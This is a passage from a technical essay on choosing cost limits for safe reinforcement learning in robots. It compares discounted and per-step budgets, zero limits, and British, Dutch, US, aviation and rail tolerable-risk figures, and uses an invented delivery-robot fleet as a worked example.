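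A designer can choose α better by starting from the events that the tail should include. In the invented fleet of 3 million trips a year, the worst 5% amounts to 150,000 trips. Suppose the company fears an accident that costs 100 and happens once in 10,000 trips, or 300 times a year. If no other trip costs anything, the CVaR at 5% is only 100 × 0.0001/0.05 = 0.2, because it averages the 300 accidents with 149,700 trips that cost nothing. The CVaR equals the accident's full cost only if α is 0.0001 or less. Converting δ into a number of trips also makes it easier to judge. For this fleet, a tolerance of 1% permits 30,000 trips a year above the stated cost.

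When α is very small, few episodes inform the estimate, so sampling error grows. This may lead a designer to choose a familiar value such as 5% or 10% instead. Reporting a conventional value is fine for making results easier to compare. But if the company uses 5% only because it can't measure anything rarer, it should limit the rare accident in some other way.

### Units and discounting

Safety Gym's limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode is 0.025 per step. Algorithms that discount later costs use yet another figure. If cost arrives at an even rate r over N steps, Ma and colleagues calculate the discounted sum as

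$$d=\frac{r\,(1-\gamma^N)}{1-\gamma}\approx\frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With r = 0.025 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the result is about 2.5. Kwon and colleagues use all three versions of this limit in one paper. They set the threshold at 0.025, divide it by 1 − γ in the constraint, and label the cost column of their results "≤25".

The table converts limits from several papers to common units. The conversions assume episodes of 1,000 steps, cost spread evenly across the steps and a discount factor of 0.99.

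| Paper and task | Limit as stated | Per step | Per 1,000 steps | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, all tasks | 25 per episode | 0.025 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Kwon and colleagues, Goal | 0.025 per step | 0.025 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Kwon and colleagues, Button | 0.02 per step | 0.02 | 20 | 2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Goal | 15 per episode | 0.015 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Ma and colleagues, both tasks | 10% of steps, or 10 discounted | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

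The limit of 10 is four times as loose as the limit of 25, even though the number is smaller. Milosevic and colleagues convert the benchmark's 25 to a limit per step by multiplying it by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. This is correct if 25 is a discounted sum. An engineer who applied the same formula to the undiscounted count, with γ = 0.99, would get a limit of 0.25 per step and allow ten times as much harm as intended.

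These conversions also fail if cost isn't spread evenly over the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, 25 hazardous steps add up to a discounted cost of 22 at the start of a 1,000-step episode, but only about 0.001 at the end. A robot could avoid hazards for the first 500 steps and then do something hazardous at every remaining step. Its discounted cost would be 0.65, well within a limit of 2.5, even though it took 20 times the 25 hazardous steps that the limit was supposed to represent.

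Discounting makes sense for money, and it helps some algorithms learn. It is hard to defend for injuries, because a pedestrian the robot hits at the end of a trip is hurt as badly as one it hits at the start. If an algorithm needs a discounted limit for training, the designer should still check the finished policy against the undiscounted count.

Costs that accrue per step also depend on the length of a step. Suppose each step of contact with a person adds 1 to the total cost. If a robot leans against someone for one second, the total rises by 10 when its controller acts ten times a second and by 20 when it acts twenty times a second. An engineer who switches to the faster controller without changing the limit d unintentionally halves the permitted contact time. Counting each contact once avoids this problem but gives a long shove the same cost as a brief touch.

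### Limits of zero

Most of these choices stop mattering when the limit is zero. Since costs can't be negative, an average of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost. A limit of zero on a tail average at any α, a running total or a discounted sum means the same thing. A zero limit therefore doesn't need to be converted from one measure to another, and nobody has to explain why it isn't slightly higher.

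Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero when any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot colliding with a person, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They accept positive limits for things like battery use and wear. They think that people who set a positive limit for catastrophes are confusing the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm.

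The SB-TRPO paper compares its algorithm with ten existing ones on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all trained with a limit of zero. The table gives results for some of the algorithms on two of the harder tasks, where a robot must reach a goal or push a box among hazards. A harmless episode is one with no cost.

| Method, with a limit of 0 | Goal: harmless episodes | Goal: reward | Push: harmless episodes | Push: reward |
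|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 47% | 2.8 | 65% | −0.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 93% | −1.4 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 72% | 0.07 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 71% | 0.53 |

The safer existing methods often earned very little or negative reward, and the others exceeded the limit by a wide margin. FOCOPS averaged a cost of 88 on the Goal task against a limit of zero. Across the four hardest tasks, no method completed more than 93% of episodes without harm. Wagner and colleagues had an interest in showing that existing methods do badly, but their own method also misses the limit of zero by a wide margin. They recommend adding separate safeguards before deployment.

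Part of the trouble comes from the multiplier, which shrinks only when cost is below the limit. Cost can't be negative, so under a limit of zero the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. If it starts low, the agent may remain unsafe for a long time, and if it overshoots, it stays too high. SB-TRPO has no such multiplier. At each update it calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve, requires a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), and increases reward as far as that requirement allows.

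Wagner and colleagues also ran the existing algorithms with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly declined. Li and colleagues similarly found that running robots used nearly all of a looser limit and gained almost nothing. These results are a good reason to try a limit of zero first.

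A limit of zero works best when the agent controls whether the cost occurs. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot must stay below a set speed, which it can always do by slowing down. CPO recorded no cost on this task and earned about as much reward as SB-TRPO. A robot on a pavement can't always prevent contact, because a pedestrian looking at a phone may walk into it. If every trip carries some chance of contact, the robot can meet a limit of zero only by staying parked.

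Suppose the delivery company sets its limit at zero anyway, and the best robots it can train touch someone on one trip in 10,000, or 300 times a year (an invented figure). These robots exceed the limit, just as they would if they touched someone on every tenth trip. The company can keep them off the pavement, or it can decide that 300 contacts a year are tolerable, but then it has to justify a positive limit.

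## Tolerable-risk figures used in engineering and where they came from

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to justify risk limits above zero for decades, because a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor has some chance of killing people for as long as it runs. Several have published the risk they tolerate, usually as a yearly probability of death, and explained why they chose it.

The figures that British industry uses most come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to other hazards at work.

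### Three regions of risk

HSE divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, it rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the broadly acceptable region, it doesn't usually ask for further reduction. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with a risk for the sake of a benefit such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

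The boundaries are yearly probabilities of death for one person. The reasons in the table come from the 1992 text.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept in any British industry |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times lower than the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
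| Broadly acceptable for either | 1 in a million | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life, which doesn't change how people behave |

To find the workers' limit, HSE looked at the most dangerous jobs that many people did, such as offshore oil work, coal mining at the face and roofing. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a risk of more than 1 in 1,000. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate. The evidence also shows only what risks workers put up with, and some may have had no safer job to go to.

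The limit for the public has a weaker basis. HSE thought it clear that the public should have at least ten times the protection of workers, but it didn't derive the factor of ten from anything. It called the limit's match with traffic deaths a coincidence.

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 on risk to the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because new stations could broadly achieve it. The figures therefore depend partly on what engineers can build, as well as on what people will tolerate.

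Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, because the average depends on whom the operator counts. Adding office staff to the calculation lowers the average without making anyone safer. A budget per delivery trip has the same weakness, since the company can lower its average by adding trips on empty streets.

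A limit on individual risk also does not determine the total number of deaths. If each of the 50,000 residents of the invented town faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from delivery robots, the robots would kill five people a year on average. At one in a million, they would kill an average of one person every 20 years.

### Equity, utility and technology

HSE reports that regulators build their criteria from three pure types, and it objects to using any of them alone.

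An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually becomes a limit on the risk any individual may face. HSE objects that regulators who apply such a limit often have to base decisions on worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality. They then overestimate the risk, which alarms the public and can make the benefits disproportionately expensive.

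A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the monetary value of the harm it prevents. HSE objects that this sets no upper bound on risk, so a person could face a very high chance of death if protection were expensive enough. The criterion also leaves out ethical views, such as the belief that some hazards are wrong to create at all. A fixed penalty in reinforcement learning likewise sets no upper bound on risk.

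Under a technology-based criterion, operators must use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE points out that furniture makers would then have to keep their factories as clean as medicine factories. The criterion can also be too lenient, since the best available controls may still leave a risk that nobody should have to bear. Limits fitted to the difficulty of a task, like those of Li and colleagues, can be too lenient in the same way.

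In HSE's framework, equity sets the ceiling on risk, a comparison of costs and benefits governs most decisions below it, and good practice sets a minimum standard of control throughout. The 1 in 10,000 figure that a designer might borrow is an equity limit, so it protects each person separately. An ordinary cost budget averages over all trips, so it does not separately protect a resident who lives beside the robots' depot.

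Regulators deal with this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, this could be someone who lives on the boundary and whose way of life exposes them to the most radiation, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE. The delivery company would similarly have to estimate the risk to the person its robots pass most often.

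### Accidents that kill many people

Individual risk does not distinguish between an accident that kills one person and one that kills a hundred. A hundred neighbours can each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a given year whether accidents would kill them separately or all at once. Regulators use the term societal risk for the frequency of accidents that harm many people together.

They usually show it on an F-N curve. If accident i happens f_i times a year on average and kills n_i people, the height of the curve at N is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill N or more:

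$$F(N)=\sum_{i:\,n_i\ge N} f_i$$

HSE gives one point as its limit. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. A single point doesn't cover accidents of other sizes, so HSE later extended it to a line. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, trace the line to a 2012 edition of HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, which cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. A line with this slope through HSE's point is

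$$F(N)\le \frac{0.01}{N}.$$

The table applies it to an invented chemical site with three possible accidents.

| Accident (invented) | Deaths | Frequency per year | F(N) at that number of deaths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 3 | 0.002 | 0.00225 | 0.0033 |
| Explosion | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| Toxic release | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The value for the fire includes the other two accidents, because they also kill three or more people. The site passes because it stays below the line at every point.

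F-N lines can fail a site that kills fewer people on average than a site they pass, because they limit the frequency of accidents at each size without limiting the total harm. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (O'Donnell, 2009) mentions published concern that the lines are poor tools for decisions, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a site has only one possible accident, which kills 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years. It fails, although it kills only 0.0125 people a year on average. A site whose curve follows the line exactly, up to 1,000 deaths, passes and kills about 0.075 people a year, six times as many.

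A limit on 50-death accidents would hardly constrain the delivery fleet, because robots that kill people one at a time could kill five or five hundred a year without ever having an accident of that size. An F-N curve is better suited to a fault that affects every robot at once, although the company would first need to decide whether deaths in different streets on the same afternoon count as one accident.

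### Canvey Island

The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from Canvey Island, at the mouth of the Thames, where people lived close to oil, gas and chemical installations. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the investigation of the site's risks began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery. HSE commissioned a risk assessment from the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate and published the first report in 1978. Nussey (1992) describes two major public inquiries at which HSE presented its evidence as levels of individual and societal risk.

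The study led to safety improvements. HSE calculated that these improvements had reduced the chance of a major accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 1991 an advisory committee on dangerous substances used this judgement to set a benchmark for ports, roads and railways, and in 2001 HSE based its general criterion on it.

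The frequency stayed the same, but the size of the accident changed. HSE's description of Canvey refers to 1,500 casualties, the committee's benchmark to 500 deaths and the 2001 criterion to 50 deaths. The 1,500 casualties may include injured people, which would bring the first two figures closer together. The drop from 500 to 50 is harder to reconcile. The committee used a slope of −1, so its line would allow an accident that kills 50 or more people once in 500 years. HSE's criterion is ten times as strict, yet the passage introducing it presents the committee as having endorsed the same limit and gives no reason for the change.

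Even without this discrepancy, the Canvey decision would be weak support for a general boundary. Ministers were judging existing installations that jobs and fuel supplies depended on. Their decision is evidence that a government would tolerate a risk of 1 in 5,000 in those circumstances, but they might also have accepted 1 in 3,000.

HSE compared this decision with the specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. The specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping the barrier to be below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred from the two cases that society tolerates a chance of major disaster of up to 1 in 1,000 a year when it has little choice, but aims for 1 in 5,000 if possible. Society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has more choice, as with nuclear power.

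HSE later used safety reports from hazardous sites to estimate how many sites exceeded the criterion. O'Donnell, who worked for HSE, puts the number at about 50 of some 1,400. *Societal risk seminar* (2009), a notice circulated by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, refers to about 55 sites likely to need revised policies on nearby building and on-site safety. The count is approximate, partly because O'Donnell describes the criterion in terms of people harmed, while HSE describes it in terms of deaths.

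About one site in 28 would have faced closure if "intolerable" had meant that an activity must stop. O'Donnell instead describes a public consultation, advisory groups and trials of new planning advice. One reason for this caution is that a limit on societal risk can block housing and industry across a wide area. He also notes that Britain had well-established criteria for individual risk but still no widely agreed criteria for societal risk.

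### What HSE says the figures can't do

HSE says its criteria are guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, not rigid benchmarks. It also says that the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite", explaining that it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and that they reflect international agreements. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. A company whose workers faced a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 would be within the limit, but that risk would be more than six times the average in farming, forestry and related work.

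A risk below one in a million a year can still be regulated. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, averaged over the whole population. HSE still took firm action, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk than the national average showed.

Public concern can also lead governments to regulate activities with a low risk of death. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for the young. The historic risk of death was low, and the authorities normally required licences only for activities that could endanger many people, such as making explosives, but public consultation supported the change.

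The criterion for 50 deaths has a narrower scope than the individual limits. HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criterion may also not be valid for a fleet of robots that moves among pedestrians, because such a fleet differs from a chemical works at least as much as a stadium does.

HSE uses a stricter figure for proposed housing near a chemical site than for existing housing. It normally advises against a significant development if a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. The 1992 text defines this as the risk of a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, which would kill susceptible people and severely distress or injure most others. HSE justifies the stricter figure on the grounds that refusing permission for new houses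 costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can cost a lot. The delivery company might likewise have to meet a stricter limit in a district it hasn't yet entered, because staying out would cost it little.

All these figures leave out most of the harm the delivery robots do. HSE's numerical criteria cover deaths, and in the invented town only one contact in 100,000 causes a death. A fleet could meet every figure in the framework and still injure people at a rate the town finds unacceptable.

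### Which British figures still apply

The HSE figures remain in use as policy, but the law does not require operators to meet them. Stanley and colleagues write that industry has accepted the figures for many years, and that sites with their own criteria usually have to show that those criteria are at least as strict. The law requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable in all three regions, but ONR states that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable.

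ONR built its current framework on the HSE documents, with its own targets for accidents at nuclear sites. The table gives the yearly frequencies.

| Harm from radiation accidents at a site | Tolerability limit | Broadly acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a given person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

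The limit for workers is ten times stricter than HSE's 1 in 1,000, but it covers only accidents, not radiation from normal work. The limit for 100 deaths is also ten times stricter than the HSE line for that number of deaths. ONR treats the targets as guidance for its inspectors. If a site exceeds a limit, ONR considers shutting it down, but may let it continue if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, as with some old waste stores that can't be made safer by shutting them down.

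The nuclear figures may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government define tolerable risk itself. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers announced an expert panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework, but said they were not reviewing the framework itself. The panel's report was due by June 2026. ONR has also consulted on revising the principles that contain its targets. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

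The government's main example concerns the broadly acceptable level, for which ONR's guidance sets a target radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year to a member of the public from a nuclear site. The government calls this overly conservative because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. In 1992 HSE equated 1 millisievert a year with a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. At that rate, the target corresponds to a risk of one in a million, and the average dose to a risk of about 1 in 7,700, which is higher than the limit for a risk that industry imposes on the public.

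The government argues that the target leads to safety upgrades with no health benefits. But it also keeps the standard model of radiation harm, in which any reduction in dose brings some benefit. Its argument must therefore be that the benefit is too small to justify the money. That argument weighs benefit against cost, whereas HSE chose the figure because people ignore risks of that size.

### Figures from other countries and industries

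Dutch regulators have used one in a million as a ceiling, whereas HSE uses it as the level below which it seldom asks for further risk reduction. A 2004 decree on sites with hazardous substances applied this limit to places with homes, schools or hospitals. It limited the yearly chance that a person who stayed at such a place all the time, without protection, would die in an accident at the hazardous site. The reasoning dates from a 1980s policy document, *Premises for Risk Management*. Children in their early teens have the lowest death rate of any age group, then about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the government decided that a hazardous activity should add no more than 1% to it.

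The Dutch guide values for societal risk also fell more steeply than the British line. An accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer, which gives a slope of −2.

| Accident kills at least | British line, per year | Dutch guide value, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

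The hypothetical chemical site that passed the British test would exceed the Dutch guide values by a factor of 100 for its explosion and 500 for its toxic release. Authorities could depart from these values if they justified the decision, so the values were less strict in law than they appear in the table.

The steeper slope reflects the belief that one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. O'Donnell reports that a review of the literature for HSE found little evidence that society feels this way because of the number of deaths alone. People react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that suggest further danger or that they blame on a company or government. On balance, opinion in HSE's project favoured leaving any extra weight for large accidents out of the calculation. Decision-makers can then consider dread and blame separately, which seems better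 than using the number of deaths as a stand-in for them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals aims for nuclear power to add no significant risk to a person's life, and it sets limits relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A second goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant, for people within ten miles, to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the limit for prompt deaths is about 5 in 10 million a year. This limit applies to an average neighbour, whereas the British limits apply to the most exposed one. It also becomes stricter if other accidental deaths become rarer.

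In aviation, the usual figure is one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would be catastrophic, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and many of the people in it. The European guidance on the safety of aircraft systems explains the calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

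$$10^{-6}\times 0.1\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

The guidance acknowledges that the number 100 is arbitrary. The limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of failure, so an engineer who applied it to a whole aircraft would require a hundred times more safety than the regulators did.

French railways have used a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good", which sets no numerical limit of its own. It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 includes this rule among its principles for accepting risk. The rule covers the overall risk to people exposed to the system, so a new system may be less safe in one respect if it compensates elsewhere. Risk is measured in whatever unit the designer uses to compare the two systems.

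The rule assumes that the old system's risk was acceptable, and its result depends on which system is used for comparison. A delivery robot might replace a van, a cyclist or the customer's own walk to the shop. The van may kill more people per delivery than the robot, while a customer on foot endangers hardly anyone.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, so the reasoning resembles that of the French rule. As adopted in 2022, the regulation offers it as an indication of what might be acceptable when a vehicle enters the market, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. Because the limit is set per hour of operation, the permitted number of deaths grows with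 the fleet. If each vehicle runs for 1,000 hours a year, one death a year would be allowed for a fleet of 10,000 vehicles and 100 for a fleet of a million.

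## Turning a tolerable-risk figure into a budget per episode

Most regulators' figures are yearly probabilities of death for one person, while the delivery company's budget is an average number of contacts per trip. To convert one into the other, the company needs to know how many people share the pavements with its robots, how often a contact kills someone and how many trips the fleet makes. Write r for the tolerated yearly risk of death, P for the population, q for the probability that a contact causes a death, and T for the number of trips per year. The budget is then

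$$d=\frac{rP}{qT}.$$

The table works through this for two of the Health and Safety Executive's figures, using the invented inputs for the fleet.

| Step | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year among 50,000 residents | 0.05 | 5 |
| Contacts per year, at 1 death per 100,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Contacts per trip, over 3 million trips (d) | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| Serious injuries per year, at 1 per 1,000 contacts | 5 | 500 |

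A robot may touch someone on about one trip in 600 at the stricter figure and on one trip in six at the looser one.

Makers of automated cars follow a similar sequence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the steps under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than a broken part. The maker picks a benchmark, derives a tolerated rate of harm from it, and turns that rate into pass-or-fail test targets. The benchmark is often the record of human drivers. For example, *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven to set a minimum average time between accidents involving pedestrians. For the robots, 5,000 contacts a year would mean one every 1.75 hours on average across the town.

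### Adding a limit for injuries

The Health and Safety Executive's figures cover only deaths, so a fleet with a budget of 0.17 would meet the limit for the public while seriously injuring one resident in 100 every year.

Two frameworks for automated cars deal with this by limiting each level of severity separately. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, divide outcomes into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and give each class a maximum frequency. They then sort incidents into types, for example collisions with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h, and estimate how much each type contributes to each class. If f_{j,k} is the frequency with which incidents of type k cause outcomes of class j, the design must satisfy

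$$\sum_k f_{j,k}<f_j^{\max}\quad\text{for every class } j.$$

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road, which it allows in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They require the car to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each of three levels of severity, with an extra safety factor. Their worked example assumes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of manual driving, figures they say they chose for clarity, not realism.

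The delivery robots have only one type of incident, so each class gives its own value of d, and the smallest applies. Werling and colleagues' example has 14 severe injuries for every death. The robots cause 100 serious injuries for every death, because they are slow and their contacts seldom kill. If the company tolerated injuries and deaths in a ratio of 14 to 1, a 1-in-a-million risk of death would correspond to 0.7 serious injuries a year. That allows 700 contacts a year, or 0.00023 per trip, about a seventh of the budget that deaths alone would give. A death-risk figure that regulators developed for chemical plants or cars will be too lenient about injuries whenever a machine injures many more people per death than those plants or cars do.

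### Dividing up the tolerated risk

The calculation so far lets the robots use the whole tolerated risk. If ten companies in the town each used a full 1 in a million, residents would face a combined risk of 1 in 100,000. If the delivery company takes a one-tenth share instead, its budget falls from 0.0017 to 0.00017 contacts per trip, or 500 contacts a year. Taking a one-tenth share changes the budget as much as cutting the tolerated risk tenfold, so the company needs a reason for choosing that share. It could count the other operators, but it would also have to guess how many will arrive later.

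The company must then divide its share among the situations in which robots touch people. Werling and colleagues give a formula for brief hazards, such as another car cutting in:

$$\lambda_{i,s}=\lambda_s\,p_b\,p_c\,p_i.$$

Here λ_s is how often the situation arises, p_b is the probability that the car reacts dangerously, p_c is the probability that a collision follows, and p_i is the probability that the collision injures someone. Their engineers start with a budget for the injury rate λ_{i,s} and solve for the largest acceptable p_b.

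Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a robot once in ten trips, half of all late reactions end in contact, and the company gives this situation half of its 0.0017 budget (all invented). Leaving out p_i, because the budget already counts contacts, the limit on p_b is 0.00083/(0.1 × 0.5), or about 1.7%, which allows one late reaction in 60 such occasions. If that is too hard to achieve, the company can give this situation part of another's share or keep the robots out of places where people often step in front of them. Werling and colleagues say that changes to where and how a system operates usually reduce risk the most.

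Such a division can be unfair even if the total is low. Warg and colleagues note that it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the tolerated deaths to collisions with children because children are harder to avoid. Training with a single budget for all contacts does not account for this unfairness, and will tend to use the budget on contacts with children if they are the hardest people to avoid.

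Under IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard for electronic systems that keep machines safe, engineers estimate the risk without protection, compare it with the tolerable risk and assign the required reduction to protective measures. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each about ten times as demanding as the one below. For a function that acts only occasionally, level 1 means cutting the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 4 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. For a function in constant use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

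In an earlier example, robots trained without a budget touched an average of 0.4 pedestrians per trip. To reach 0.0017, the company needs a 240-fold reduction. The reductions from successive layers of protection multiply, unlike shares of a budget, which add up across situations. If the company fits a separate emergency brake that prevents nine contacts in ten, the trained policy needs to achieve only a 24-fold reduction, so its own budget, measured with the brake switched off, could be 0.017 contacts per trip.

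The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Werling and colleagues illustrate it with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. After 1,000 test encounters in which the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, they estimate that the combined system fails about once in 90,000 encounters, assuming independence. If fog blinded two of the sensors at once in one encounter out of 1,000, the failure rate would be about 90 times higher. The robot's policy and its emergency brake could also fail together if both relied on the same camera.

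Sorting requirements into levels can also hide how risks add up. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives each safety goal a level from A to D, and the components that serve the goal inherit its level. Warg and colleagues object that thousands of software components could each meet level A while their combined failures made the whole car much less safe than level A suggests. They accept that the standard's writers didn't intend this result and had simpler systems in mind. A numerical budget avoids the problem because the designer can add up the components' shares and check whether they exceed the total.

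### Larger fleets

The number of trips, T, is in the denominator of the formula, so a budget per trip is correct for only one fleet size. If the company grows to 30 million trips a year in the same town and keeps d at 0.0017, the budget allows about 50,000 contacts a year, and one death every two years instead of one every 20. To keep each resident's risk at 1 in a million, the company must lower d to 0.00017. The engineers who trained the policy may never learn that its budget is out of date, because an expansion looks like a commercial decision.

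A low hourly risk can add up to a substantial total. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a conference talk on acceptable risk, gives the example of a driver-assistance system that causes 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. If 100,000 cars each use the system for 1,000 hours over their lifetime, it runs for 100 million hours in total. The expected number of deaths is then 0.1, so the chance of at least one is about 10%. With a million cars, the chance would be 63%.

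Fraunhofer proposes a stricter criterion, "effectively no fleet incidents", under which a critical event should be so improbable that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. Fraunhofer prefers to count violations of safety requirements and weight them by how critical they are, usually with the help of expert judgement. For simplicity, we apply the criterion to deaths instead. At 0.0017 contacts per trip, the fleet has a 39% chance of killing someone within ten years. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a budget about a tenth as large.

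This criterion has a loophole if each company applies it separately. If two companies each ran half the fleet, each could have a 5% chance of causing a death, so the town would face nearly 10% with the same number of robots. Any limit on an operator's total harm has the same loophole. Someone has to set the total for the town and divide it among the operators, which no operator can do alone.

### People who meet more robots

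The formula also treats all residents as if they met robots equally often. A newspaper seller with a stall outside the robots' depot might meet them 50 times as often as the average resident. If every meeting is equally dangerous, a budget of 0.0017 gives her a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, while the town's average is 1 in a million. A budget of 0.17 gives her a risk of 1 in 200, which is five times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for workers in dangerous industries.

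*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay on self-driving cars, makes the general point that fewer deaths per mile are necessary for public acceptance but not sufficient, because risk can still concentrate in hot spots. If the company sets its budget by the most exposed person, as British regulators do, it must divide d by 50:

$$d=\frac{rP}{50\,qT}\approx 0.000033.$$

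The fleet could then touch only 100 people a year, or ten if it were also allowed only one-tenth of the tolerated risk.

These choices decide whether the company can operate. If, as before, the best robots it can train touch someone on one trip in 10,000, or 300 times a year, they meet both the average budget of 0.0017 and the one-tenth share of 0.00017. But they exceed the budget that would protect the newspaper seller by a factor of three. To keep operating, the company could honestly choose the averages that suit it. It could also send most of the robots out by another route, which would be a less expensive way to protect one street than lowering d for the entire town. If she met the robots only 15 times as often as the average resident, her risk would fall just below 1 in a million with the robots the company already has.

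### Faults that affect every robot

All these budgets limit an average over trips, so contacts spread over a year count the same as contacts on a single afternoon. Robots that run the same software can fail at the same time. The essay on self-driving cars points out that a good safety record gives no assurance about the future if an update introduces a serious fault.

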